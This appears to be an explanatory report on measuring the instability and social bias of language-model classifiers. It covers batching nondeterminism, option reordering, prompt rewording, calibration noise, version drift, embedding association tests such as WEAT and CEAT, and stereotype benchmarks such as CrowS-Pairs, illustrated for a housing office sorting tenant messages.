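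At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, but answers can still vary because the scores themselves can change. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A busy server processes several customers' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, whom Willison (2025) quotes, concluded that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers, since batch size changes with load. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that the arithmetic need not involve any randomness. The same batch could give the same result every time, but customers can't control which other requests are in their batch.

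These tiny differences change the chosen token only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran texts through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, first one at a time and then in batches of 32. The model's preferred next token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of positions where the top two scores were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts one at a time again changed nothing.

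Probabilities also vary most near 50% and least near 0% and 100%. With two labels, a small shift δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% by 2.5 percentage points and a probability of 99% by 0.1 points. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of hardware and found significant variation between 20% and 80% but negligible variation near 0% and 100%.

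A model that writes out its reasoning before giving a label has more chances to diverge between runs, because one changed token alters the input for every later token. On school maths problems, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of the written solutions differed at some point between single and batched runs, though solutions can differ in wording and still reach the same answer. Extra training to widen the gap between the top two tokens reduced this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

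Besides batching, another hidden cause of variance is a server's reuse of stored calculations from an earlier prompt with the same opening. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time and examined the differences this reuse produces. The housing office would probably encounter them, since all its requests begin with the same instructions.

People who run their own models can remove much of this variation, but doing so takes more memory and computing or more time. In a separate comparison of number formats, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changed tokens with one 16-bit format, 45 with another and none with a 32-bit format, which takes roughly twice the memory and computing. ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* cites a test in which software that gives the same result for any batch size increased the time for a task from 26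 seconds to 55, which further work reduced to 42.

A short trial can also miss the effect of batching. One version of Qwen2.5-0.5B showed no effect on 512-token texts, but on 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 changed the gap between the top two scores at more than half of the positions. The office should test with messages that vary in length as much as its real ones.

Repeating a request to an agent requires restoring its memory and tool results too. Hydari and Iqbal recommend recording these with the rest of the context and replaying them.

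### Reordering the options

*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) compared identical requests with ones that reordered the answer options. It used 1,700 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,200 came from a graduate-level test with 4 to 10 options and 500 from law exams with up to 32. Each model answered every question with the options in their original order, in reverse and in six random orders, and also answered it eight times in the original order. The study covered two versions of Jev, twelve open models that imitate it, and six generative models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

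Jev 1.13 answered about half the questions correctly in every order, and its accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the number of questions it had answered wrongly at least once rose from 845 in the original order to 1,076 after all eight orders. Of the 855 questions it answered correctly in the original order, it got 231 wrong in at least one other order and the remaining 73.0% right every time. For Jev 1.14, the number of questions answered wrongly at least once rose from 840 to 1,079.

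When the order is reversed, gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancel. Jev 1.14 lost 113 correct answers, gained 120, and moved from one wrong answer to another on 176 questions. Its accuracy rose by 0.4 points while 24% of its answers changed. One of the imitations, AutoTrust-JEV-9B, changed its answers on 714 questions and had a net gain of three correct answers.

A count of questions ever answered wrongly can't go down, so some growth is inevitable for any model that varies at all. The identical requests show how much to expect without reordering:

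| Model | Same answer to eight identical requests | Initial successes lost, identical requests | Initial successes lost, reordered | Gain from voting over reordered answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 84.9% | 9.2% | 27.0% | 0.96 |
| Jev 1.14 | 83.6% | 8.8% | 27.8% | 1.01 |
| Twelve imitations of Jev | 91.9–100% | 0–1.3% | 23.2–64.2% | 0.74–2.49 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 53.7% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 4.11 |
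| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 5.63 |

The imitations show most clearly why repeating identical requests is not enough to measure variance. One of them, AutoTrust-JEV-27B-v1.1, gave exactly the same answer to every identical request but lost 23.2% of its initial successes when the order of the options changed. By contrast, most of GLM-5.3-Flash's instability already appeared when identical requests were repeated.

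The other four generative models retained more of their correct answers than Jev did, up to 88.9% for GPT-6.1-sol. They also answered more questions correctly initially, so Song and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 487 questions that Jev and all six generative models initially got right. Retention was 98.4% for GPT-6.1-sol, about 85% for both versions of Jev and 69.6% for GLM-5.3-Flash. A model that returns probabilities over a list of options can still be sensitive to the order of the list.

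Reversing the options once exposed only 105 of Jev 1.13's 231 lost answers, and the eighth presentation still exposed 11 that the previous seven had not. Because each option kept its identifier when it moved, the experiment can't separate the effect of position from the effect of unusual identifier sequences.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to sorting messages, because the questions were hard. On another test, where Jev averaged about 86%, it lost 8.7% to 10.2% of its initially correct answers when the options were reordered, compared with 1.1% to 2.7% when the questions were repeated. On a third test, in which every question had four options, it lost 16.4% to 22.1% when they were reordered. The housing office has only two labels, so it can run every message in its test set with both orders.

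### Voting and unanimous answers

Averaging over shuffled orders turns an order preference into variance, but a vote over those orders raised Jev's accuracy by only about one point. Song and colleagues could not distinguish the result from that of a vote over eight identical requests. On more than half of the law questions where Jev changed its answer, it never chose the correct option in any order, so voting could not help. GLM-5.3-Flash gained more because its changing answers included the correct one more often.

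Unanimity was also a weak safeguard against error. Each version of Jev chose the same answer in all eight orders for 58% to 59% of the questions, and 37% to 38% of those unanimous answers were wrong. For the generative models, 18% to 22% of unanimous answers were wrong. On the test where Jev averaged 86%, 8% to 9% of unanimous answers were wrong. An office that sends staff only the messages with conflicting answers would therefore miss an unknown number of errors, which it could estimate only by checking a sample of the unanimous cases.

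### Rewording the question

Rewording is harder to test than reordering because the tester has to write new questions with the same correct answers. *Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, solved this by generating texts whose labels follow from a written rule. In one task, a model rates the priority of a customer's message from 0 to 4. The message gets 0, 1 or 2 points for the issue, one more if the customer is angry, and one more if the customer has a premium account. The researchers wrote the rule in full and then five paraphrases of it.

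Jev 1.13's accuracy on the same 500 messages ranged from 70.8% to 94.6% depending on the wording of the request, with a median of 87.4%.

Sensitivity to wording depended heavily on the task. Jev's flip rate across the paraphrases was 20.9% for priority, 2.9% for choosing which department should handle a message, and 0.3% for judging whether the customer was angry. Position mattered little in the choice of department, where Jev picked the first of six options 17.9% of the time, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance. A small classifier that the researchers had fine-tuned for each question gave the same answers under every wording, because its input includes only the message and not the instructions.

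The gap between the best and worst wording tends to grow as the tester tries more wordings, and it can reflect one bad prompt that nobody would use (ICLR Blogposts). Sharma and colleagues settled on their wordings before testing and reported the median alongside the range, which makes the result easier to interpret.

### Separating calibration error from chance

Chance also affects measured calibration error. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives each of 100 messages an 80% chance of being urgent. The share that turns out to be urgent will typically differ from 80% by about 3 percentage points, so a calibration error of 3 points measured on such a sample is not evidence of a fault.

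Sharma and colleagues estimate this noise by simulation. They randomly mark each answer correct with probability equal to the model's stated confidence, then calculate the calibration error of the simulated results. They do this 200 times and average the errors. The model's real calibration error divided by this average is about 1 for a perfectly calibrated model, but can reach about 1.5 by chance.

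With 500 messages, the expected noise ranged from 0.2 to 4.9 percentage points across questions, so a raw error that is unremarkable on one question could be alarming on another. For priority, Jev's ratio of raw error to expected noise was 2.2, and its confidence was generally too low. Gemma 4 31B, a general model restricted to the answer letters, had a ratio of 25.4 and was far too confident.

A high ratio shows that an error is real, but not that it is large enough to matter. When Jev judged the urgency of suspicious emails, its ratio was 1.9, almost as high as for priority, yet it answered every question correctly. By a related measure that doesn't sort answers into bins, its calibration error was 0.4 points for urgency and 8.1 points for priority. The office should look at both the ratio and the size of the error.

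### A protocol for wordings, repeats and models

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) presents a draft protocol, released in January, for researchers who use language models to label business documents. The protocol sets the number of prompt wordings, the number of repeated samples for each wording, and the number of models. For a single label, the minimum is three wordings, ten samples and one model, or 30 requests per text. The recommended design uses three to five wordings, 20 samples and two models, or 120 to 200 requests per text.

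Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement theory on which the protocol draws, explains why it doesn't simply ask for more repeats. For one model that returns a score or probability, the variance of the average is

*V*_wording/*P* + *V*_repeat/(*PS*)

*V*_wording is the variance between wordings, and *V*_repeat is the variance between repeats of one wording. If they are 0.02 and 0.04, the average of 30 requests has a variance of 0.021 with thirty repeats of one wording, 0.008 with ten repeats of each of three wordings, and 0.003 with three repeats of each of ten wordings. More wordings lower the variance further because repeating a wording reduces only the contribution from *V*_repeat.

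The protocol measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two wordings each mark 5% of messages urgent and agree on 92% of all messages. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.05² + 0.95², or 90.5%, of messages, so kappa is only 0.16. Camuffo and colleagues recommend sending cases to people or revising the design when kappa falls below 0.4.

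At the recommended level, labelling 5,000 messages would take 600,000 to a million requests. The housing office would do better to apply the protocol to a few hundred messages, find out whether wordings, repeats or models cause most of the variance, and concentrate on that source. Camuffo and colleagues acknowledge that the best way to divide the requests is still unknown.

They support using several models with an experiment in which six models each chose the more promising of two business plans 20 times. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the first plan every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it in 15% of its answers. All the models judged the same pair of plans, so the experiment can't show how often models disagree across a collection of texts.

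### Testing a new version

To detect a change of version, the office needs a fixed set of messages and a record of the old model's answers. Sharma and colleagues ran a fixed set of 200 items at the start of each session with Jev and compared the answers with the last accepted run. They found no drift, but had a rule never to combine results from before and after a detected change. Camuffo and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set whenever the vendor, version or numerical precision changes.

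If an update changes 1% of labels, a set of 200 messages has an 87% chance of containing at least one whose label changes. But a single change could be ordinary variation, so the office should run the set several times on the old version while it is still available. If 9% of labels change under the new version, that deserves much more attention if 2% changed between identical runs of the old version than if 8% did.

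The measured difference between two model versions also depends on the test questions. Jev 1.13 and 1.14 made almost the same number of initial errors on Song and colleagues' 1,700 questions, but on the 198 four-option questions the older version averaged 76.6% and the newer one 72.6%, a difference of about eight questions. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time and provides a system fingerprint for tracking these changes.

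### Which changes count as errors

When a model gives different labels to identical requests, no difference in the message or the instructions can explain the change. Reordering the label options also leaves the question unchanged, unless the order carries meaning, as it does on a scale from mild to severe. Rewording, however, can change the question.

Camuffo and colleagues report that small design choices shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. The largest shift came from telling GPT-4o to take the role of an environmental activist instead of the founder when judging a business plan's chance of success. Asking which plan was better written, instead of which was more likely to succeed, shifted results by about 13 points, but a shift is expected there because the questions are different. Rewordings meant to preserve the meaning give better evidence of instability. Restructuring the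 question's clauses moved results by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings, while replacing words with synonyms made no significant difference.

It can be hard to tell whether an altered request still asks the same question. Jev's accuracy at identifying phishing emails fell from 99% to 76% when the question became "Is it safe to treat this message as genuine?" Sharma and colleagues treat this as the reverse of the original question, but a cautious person might think that an email is probably genuine and still not safe to treat as genuine.

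Hints raise a similar problem. One of the benchmark's deliberately misleading prompts includes a hint that most messages are routine and that 1 is the typical priority. This hint should change nothing, because the benchmark's written rule determines the answer. But if the housing office tells a model that few of today's messages are urgent, the model should be less likely to mark a borderline message urgent.

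The office can test a doubtful rewording on its own staff by giving half of them the original wording and half the new one, then having everyone label the same messages. If staff who read different wordings disagree much more often than staff who read the same one, the rewording has changed the question, and the model's flips may be reasonable.

Flips between identical requests are a problem even when staff disagree about the right label. If half the staff would call a dripping pipe urgent, either label is defensible, and a model that alternates between them loses no accuracy on average. But two tenants who report the same drip in the same words would get different service. The office could also compare flip rates for tenants writing in their first language and those writing in a second, since labels for one group can depend more on chance even when accuracy is equal.

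## Embedding-based measures

The tests so far used the labels or probabilities that a model returns. Embedding-based measures are based on how the model represents words and texts. They need no labelled messages, so the housing office could use them before staff agree which messages are urgent.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings *a* and *b* is cosine similarity:

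cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The dot product *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers in the two lists, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. The similarity is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

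A single similarity score is hard to interpret because the embeddings inside a language model often point in a narrow range of directions, which can make even unrelated texts look similar. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites research in which this unevenness, called anisotropy, made cosine similarity a less reliable measure of meaning. Most tests therefore compare similarity scores with one another.

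### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), adapted from a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair words from different categories. WEAT uses cosine similarity between word embeddings in place of reaction times.

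The tester chooses four lists of words. The target sets *X* and *Y* contain the things to compare, such as eight male names and eight female names. The attribute sets *A* and *B* contain the possible associations, such as words about careers and words about family. Each target word *w* gets an association score:

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

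A name with a positive score is closer to the career words. The effect size *d* then compares the two sets of names:

*d* = (mean *s* over *X* − mean *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the target words

Suppose two male names score 0.3 and 0.1, and two female names score −0.1 and −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, which differ by 0.4. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.258, so *d* is about 1.55.

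A permutation test checks whether an arbitrary division of the same words would give an equally large difference. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) explains that without this check, a large effect size could be an artefact of how the embeddings happen to be arranged. The test pools the target words and splits them into two equal sets in every possible way. The *p*-value is the share of splits that give a difference at least as large as the original. Four names allow only six splits, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 1/6, or 0.17, and the effect size of 1.55 is not significant. Caliskan and colleagues' formula counts only splits that give a strictly larger difference, which would give these four names a *p*-value of zero. Eight names on each side allow 12,870 splits, so the difference between the two conventions hardly matters.

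Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe, a set of word embeddings trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81 and a *p*-value below 0.001. They also scored 50 occupation words by how closely each was associated with women. The scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of US workers in each occupation who were women. An association can thus reflect a fact about the labour market as well as a prejudice, and neither would justify preferring one applicant's name to another's.

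### What the effect size leaves out

If every score in the example were ten times smaller, the averages would differ by 0.04 and the standard deviation would be about 0.026, but the effect size would still be 1.55. The effect size measures how far apart the two sets' average scores are relative to the spread of the scores, so it doesn't show how large the association is.

The effect size also can't exceed 2 when the sets are the same size, and it comes close to 2 whenever the words within each set have nearly identical scores, however small the gap between the sets. A value of 1.81 therefore doesn't by itself show an enormous bias. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a mathematical proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

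One remedy is to report the plain difference as well. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action* (2026) tests text encoders by subtracting an occupation's average similarity to female words from its average similarity to male words, without rescaling the result. This would distinguish a difference of 0.4 from one of 0.04. Comparing plain differences between models is still risky, because a model whose embeddings are close together will have smaller differences of every kind.

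### From words to sentences and contexts

GloVe gives each word one fixed embedding, but in a modern language model a word's embedding depends on the surrounding text. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) therefore applies the same arithmetic to whole sentences. Its Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) inserts each word into templates that add as little meaning as possible, producing sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Jamel is here".

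The sentence version gave an effect size of 1.74 for names and careers with averaged GloVe embeddings, and 0.08 with BERT, a language model from 2018. May and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT was less biased, because the test can detect a bias but can't rule one out.

The office could use SEAT on second-language phrasing, which single words can't capture. *X* and *Y* would be matched messages in the two kinds of English, and *A* and *B* would be sentences describing emergencies and routine requests.

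Templates are unlike anything people normally write, so Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced them with Reddit comments. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) collects up to 10,000 sentences containing each word. Software picks one sentence per word at random, takes the word's embedding in that sentence and calculates an effect size. It repeats this many times and combines the results in a weighted average:

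combined effect size = Σ *vᵢdᵢ* / Σ *vᵢ*, where *vᵢ* = 1/(*Vᵢ* + *τ*²)

*How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) describes *Vᵢ* as the statistical uncertainty of one effect size, expressed as a variance, and *τ*² as the variance between draws of sentences. Suppose *τ*² is 0.1 and two draws give effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.2, with *Vᵢ* of 0.1 and 0.3. The weights, 1/(*Vᵢ* + *τ*²), are 5 and 2.5, so the combined effect size is 0.6.

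The spread between draws measures how much the association varies with context. Suppose the effect sizes are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the association reverses in about 2% of draws, but if it is 0.8, it does so in about 40%, and the average describes very few of the contexts in which the word appears.

Guo and Caliskan found a statistically significant average in every test on all four of their models, but with many draws even a small average can be significant. With 10,000 draws, the default in the software that *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) used, a standard deviation of 0.8 gives a standard error of only 0.008. All the draws also use the same word lists, so adding sentences can't show whether other words for the same groups would give the same result.

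### How much the wording matters

The choice of words strongly affects the results. May and colleagues expected comparisons of mathematics with art and of science with art to show similar associations with gender. For BERT, the *p*-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. For GPT, an early OpenAI model, they were 0.89 and 0.0001. The researchers suggest that the templates carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure for these models.

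Software errors add to the confusion. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran several of these tests and found that the original SEAT code had retrieved the wrong embeddings from the ELMo model. Correcting the mistake changed ELMo's effect size for gender and careers from −0.38 to 1.38. Another team had reused the code and published the same error. BERT's effect size also changed, from −0.34 to 1.05, although the original code had no such mistake for BERT. This was probably because Husse and Spitz had cleaned up the templates and used a slightly different version of the model.

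CEAT was more stable. Husse and Spitz reproduced its results closely, except that two tests on GPT-2 changed sign. They attribute the sign changes to differences in how compound words were written in the word lists. To represent a stereotype about African Americans, they used "fried-chicken", while Guo and Caliskan shortened it to "chicken".

Lists of names are a particular weakness because a name also suggests an age, a religion and a social class. May and colleagues found significant associations more often with names than with terms such as "woman" and "man". A tester who uses only names might therefore measure a reaction to old-fashioned names and report it as a reaction to race or gender.

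### How a classifier inherits an association

An association in the embeddings affects a classifier's decisions only if the classifier uses it. Caliskan and colleagues give the example of a deliberately simple tool that judges film reviews by scoring each word on its closeness to positive and negative words and adding up the scores. In GloVe, European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are, so changing an actor's name would change the review's score.

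The housing office's simplest classifier, which picks the label description closest to the message, works in much the same way. It marks a message "urgent" when

cos(message, "urgent") − cos(message, "not urgent") > 0

The left side is the WEAT association score with one phrase in each attribute set. If rewriting lowers a message's score by 0.03, the label changes for a message that scored 0.02 in first-language English but not for one that scored 0.20. The plain difference is much more informative than *d* for this classifier, because the office can compare it with how far its messages lie from the boundary.

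A fitted classifier gives the numbers in an embedding different weights. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, describe a version that runs on an ordinary computer. They put each sentence into a prompt that states the task, such as whether a piece of financial news is positive, negative or neutral, and feed the prompt to Llama 2 7B, a small model that anyone can download. Instead of reading its answer, they take the 4,096 numbers in its final layer as the embedding *e*. For two classes, logistic regression converts these into a probability:

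*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀ + *a* · *e*)))

The software chooses the weights *a* and the constant *a*₀ to fit the labelled examples, with a penalty on large weights.

Across 17 tasks, this method averaged 80% accuracy with 100 labelled examples. The same model's written answers averaged 62%, and those of GPT-4, a leading model at the time of the tests in 2023, averaged 77%. As in Laubrock's experiments, the model's internal state held information that wasn't reflected in its answers. But the regression can also use information about the writer.

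Suppose rewriting a message in second-language English changes its embedding from *e* to *e*′. The log-odds of "urgent", *a*₀ + *a* · *e*, then change by *a* · (*e*′ − *e*). If this shift is −0.6, a message with log-odds of 0.2 falls from a 55% chance of being urgent to 40%. If the shift is zero, the label stays the same even if the two embeddings are very different. Because the office has both the weights and the embeddings, it can calculate the average shift over its matched pairs, which directly measures the effect of the rewriting on the log-odds used for the decision.

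The office's own labels also influence the shift. If most of the urgent messages in its training sample happen to come from first-language tenants, the regression can learn fluent English as a sign of urgency. Small samples make such accidents more likely. Buckmann and Hill calculate the expected number of embedding dimensions that would perfectly separate two classes by luck, with *n* examples of each:

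4,096 × 2(*n*!)² / (2*n*)!

For seven urgent and seven non-urgent messages, the result is about 2.4. The method works better than this suggests because the dimensions are highly correlated, so the classifier doesn't have to find the few useful ones.

To explain individual decisions, Buckmann and Hill delete one word at a time and record how the score changes. The resulting word rankings correlated at only 0.31 with one researcher's judgement of the words' importance, but deleting whole grammatical units raised the correlation to 0.66. They think that removing single words leaves ungrammatical text, which disturbs the scores. This is a particular concern for an office studying second-language English, because the classifier may be reacting to the broken grammar itself.

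### Training data and task performance

The largest study of where these associations come from is *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025). It ran 26 association tests on each of 131 versions of CLIP, a type of model that learns to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. Each test compared how closely the model associated two categories with pleasantness. The pairs included flowers and insects, women and men, and European Americans and African Americans.

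The training dataset predicted the effect sizes, but the model's architecture, its size and the amount of data did not. Models trained on data that a neural network had filtered for quality had effect sizes about 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic word. The comparison adjusts for architecture and model size, but the datasets differ in too many ways to show which difference was responsible.

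Ghate and colleagues also compared the effect sizes with the models' performance on 35 image tasks. Models that performed better tended to associate flowers with pleasantness more strongly, relative to insects, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.69 depending on whether the tests used pictures, text or both. For musical instruments relative to weapons, the correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. One would expect this if learning about the world includes learning what people find pleasant.

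The results for people were much less consistent. Race had a significant correlation of 0.35 when all materials were pictures, but most other correlations for race and age were not significant. Two correlations for gender were negative, −0.51 and −0.27, so better models tended to associate men more with pleasantness. The general claim that better models are more biased therefore rests largely on the results for flowers, insects, instruments and weapons. The study also compared associations with accuracy, which is different from whether the models treat people fairly.

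The choice of words also affected these results. When the researchers replaced the original pleasant and unpleasant words with ones that people had rated, the variance of the same models' text-only effect sizes fell by about a third.

### Concept directions inside a model

Word lists represent a concept such as "doctor" or "good service" only crudely. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) proposes BiasLens, which instead represents each concept as a direction in the model's activations.

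To represent a concept such as "doctor", GPT-4o first writes sentences containing it, and a simple classifier learns to separate the tested model's internal states for those sentences from its states for random web text. The software then gives the tested model a neutral prompt and shifts its internal state along the direction given by the classifier's weights, layer by layer, until the classifier assigns a 99.9% probability to the concept being present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the internal state as a long list of features of which only a few are active, processes the final state with and without the shift. The difference between the two lists, after rescaling, represents the concept.

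The bias score compares a target concept *t* with two reference concepts *r*₁ and *r*₂:

score = |cos(*t*, *r*₁) − cos(*t*, *r*₂)|

If "doctor" has a similarity of 0.42 to "male" and 0.30 to "female", the score is 0.12. Swapping the two similarities would give the same score, so the user has to look at them to see which group the model associates more closely with "doctor".

To find out whether the scores correspond to behaviour, the researchers had three models classify restaurant and film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked six concepts, such as food and service, by their BiasLens scores and by four measures of the models' classifications. The table gives the correlations between the rankings:

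| Model | Gap in F1 | Gap in recall (equal opportunity) | Sensitivity to a changed context | Gap in share of positive labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.94 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71 | −0.94 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

The paper's abstract reports strong agreement, with correlations above 0.85, but only four of these twelve correlations are that high. On Llama, BiasLens's ranking of the concepts almost perfectly matched one measure's ranking and almost exactly reversed another's. The comparison also covers only six concepts, and two unrelated rankings of six items have a correlation of at least 0.77, positive or negative, about 10% of the time.

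The agreement with the gap in F1 is the most encouraging result because it is positive for all three models. But a user who wants equal recall for two groups of tenants can't rely on BiasLens to show where the gap in recall is largest.

### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Detecting a change in a model's associations may be easier than judging the associations in isolation. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) extends SEAT to compare a fine-tuned model with the model it came from. Fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings, so the paper describes each sentence by its similarities to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences. It then measures whether sentences about a group are closer to negative statements, such as "This person is unreliable", in the fine-tuned model than in the original.

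The team fine-tuned versions of three models to be more harmful, to varying degrees, and compared this shift with changes in the models' output on three benchmarks. The two moved together in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and training method. The shift was a better indicator of whether a model had undergone harmful fine-tuning than of how much harmful data was used or which groups it affected. It is not known whether the method would detect the milder side effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

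The comparison takes about three minutes per model, so an office that downloads its models could run it on every update. A small shift would not mean the new version is fair, since the old one may already have been biased.

### Closed models

Guo and Caliskan had access to GPT-3 but had to leave it out of their tests because OpenAI's service did not supply the embeddings. Jev's users have the same problem. Some vendors sell embeddings from a separate model, but tests of that model are not reliable evidence about the one that assigns the labels. BiasLens and the comparison with an earlier version need even more access, because they use the model's internal states.

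### Searching for problems

These measures may be most useful for finding problems that nobody thought to test for. A matched-pair test can only detect a bias that the tester has imagined. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) gives the example of an American expert who might not think to test Indian surnames for associations with caste. Its method groups names automatically and looks for words that are unusually close to each group. Survey respondents judged that the associations it found largely matched common stereotypes.

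Guo and Caliskan built a similar search for words associated with people who belong to two groups at once. It was 81.6% accurate at identifying words that earlier research had linked to African American women, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Some of these associations, such as "hair weaves", aren't linked to African Americans in general or to women in general, so separate tests for race and gender would miss them.

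The 2018 paper argues that finding nothing in such a search is evidence that an embedding has no bias. An empty result from a broad search is more informative than one from a single test with fixed lists, but May and colleagues' warning still applies, because there may be bias in words or contexts that the search didn't cover.

If the housing office has access to embeddings, it could rank several hundred phrases from old messages by how close they are to "emergency" and "routine request". Staff might notice that very polite openings, or phrases common among speakers of one language, are unusually close to "routine request". They could then create matched pairs of messages, with and without those phrases, and check whether the labels change. The pairs should use messages that were not in the search, because the most extreme of several hundred scores is usually partly due to chance.

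## Probability-based measures

The housing office can't run embedding tests on Jev, but it can examine Jev's probabilities, which show changes too small to alter the label. For example, a new wording might lower the probability Jev assigns to "urgent" from 90% to 55% without changing the message's label.

### Scoring stereotyped sentences

CrowS-Pairs, the benchmark that Yahia and colleagues used to track bias during training, began as a test for models such as BERT, which fill in a missing word using the text on both sides of it. For *CrowS-Pairs*, Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) paid people to write sentences that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States. The writers then changed as few words as possible to make each sentence about an advantaged group. A typical pair is "Women don't know how to drive" and "Men don't know how to drive". The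 original version has 1,508 pairs.

To score a sentence, software hides each word that the two sentences share, one at a time, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the hidden words:

score(*S*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*uᵢ* | the rest of *S*)

The log-probability difference for a pair is

*d* = score(stereotyped sentence) − score(other sentence)

The benchmark reports the percentage of pairs in which *d* is positive. BERT scored 60.5%, and two later models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, scored 64.1% and 67.0%. The software never hides "women" or "men", so one sentence in a pair doesn't score higher than the other just because its word is more common.

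StereoSet keeps the group the same and changes the description. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, give the example "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", which a model can complete with "soft", "determined" or "fish". The stereotype score, *ss*, is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the stereotyped word a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The language modelling score, *lms*, is the percentage in which it prefers a meaningful word to the unrelated one. A third score combines them:

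*icat* = *lms* × min(*ss*, 100 − *ss*)/50

A model with an *lms* of 90 and an *ss* of 60 gets a combined score of 90 × 40/50, or 72. A model that chooses at random has an *ss* of 50, which is supposed to be ideal, but its combined score is only 50 because it also chooses "fish" half the time.

Generative models such as Llama predict each word only from the words before it, so Nangia and colleagues' method doesn't work on them directly. *MASCRDM* (2026) instead adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the sentence, including the changed word. Including that word can reverse the result. Suppose the shared words are about 1.6 times as probable after "women" as after "men", so that *d* is 0.5. If the model gives "men" twice the probability of "women" as the first word, the difference for the whole sentence is 0.5 − 0.7, or −0.2, and the pair no longer counts as stereotyped. *An Empirical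 Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) compares only the probabilities of the changed words. Published CrowS-Pairs scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same rule.

### What a score of 50% shows

Nangia and colleagues call 50% the ideal score. A score of 50% shows little more than that the model preferred the stereotyped sentence about as often as the other one.

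Chance alone can move the score away from 50%. With 1,508 independent pairs, a model with no overall preference would usually score between 47.5% and 52.5%. For the 60 pairs about disability, the range is 37% to 63%.

Opposite preferences can also cancel out in the overall percentage. After 20,000 training steps, the OLMo 2 1B model that Yahia and colleagues tested scored 56% overall, but 75% on disability and 37% on religion. The percentage doesn't reflect the size of each preference either. If a model strongly favours the stereotype in half the pairs, with a *d* of 4, and barely favours the other sentence in the rest, with a *d* of −0.1, it scores 50% although its average difference is 1.95. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) reports both the percentage and the average difference, which would make such a case visible.

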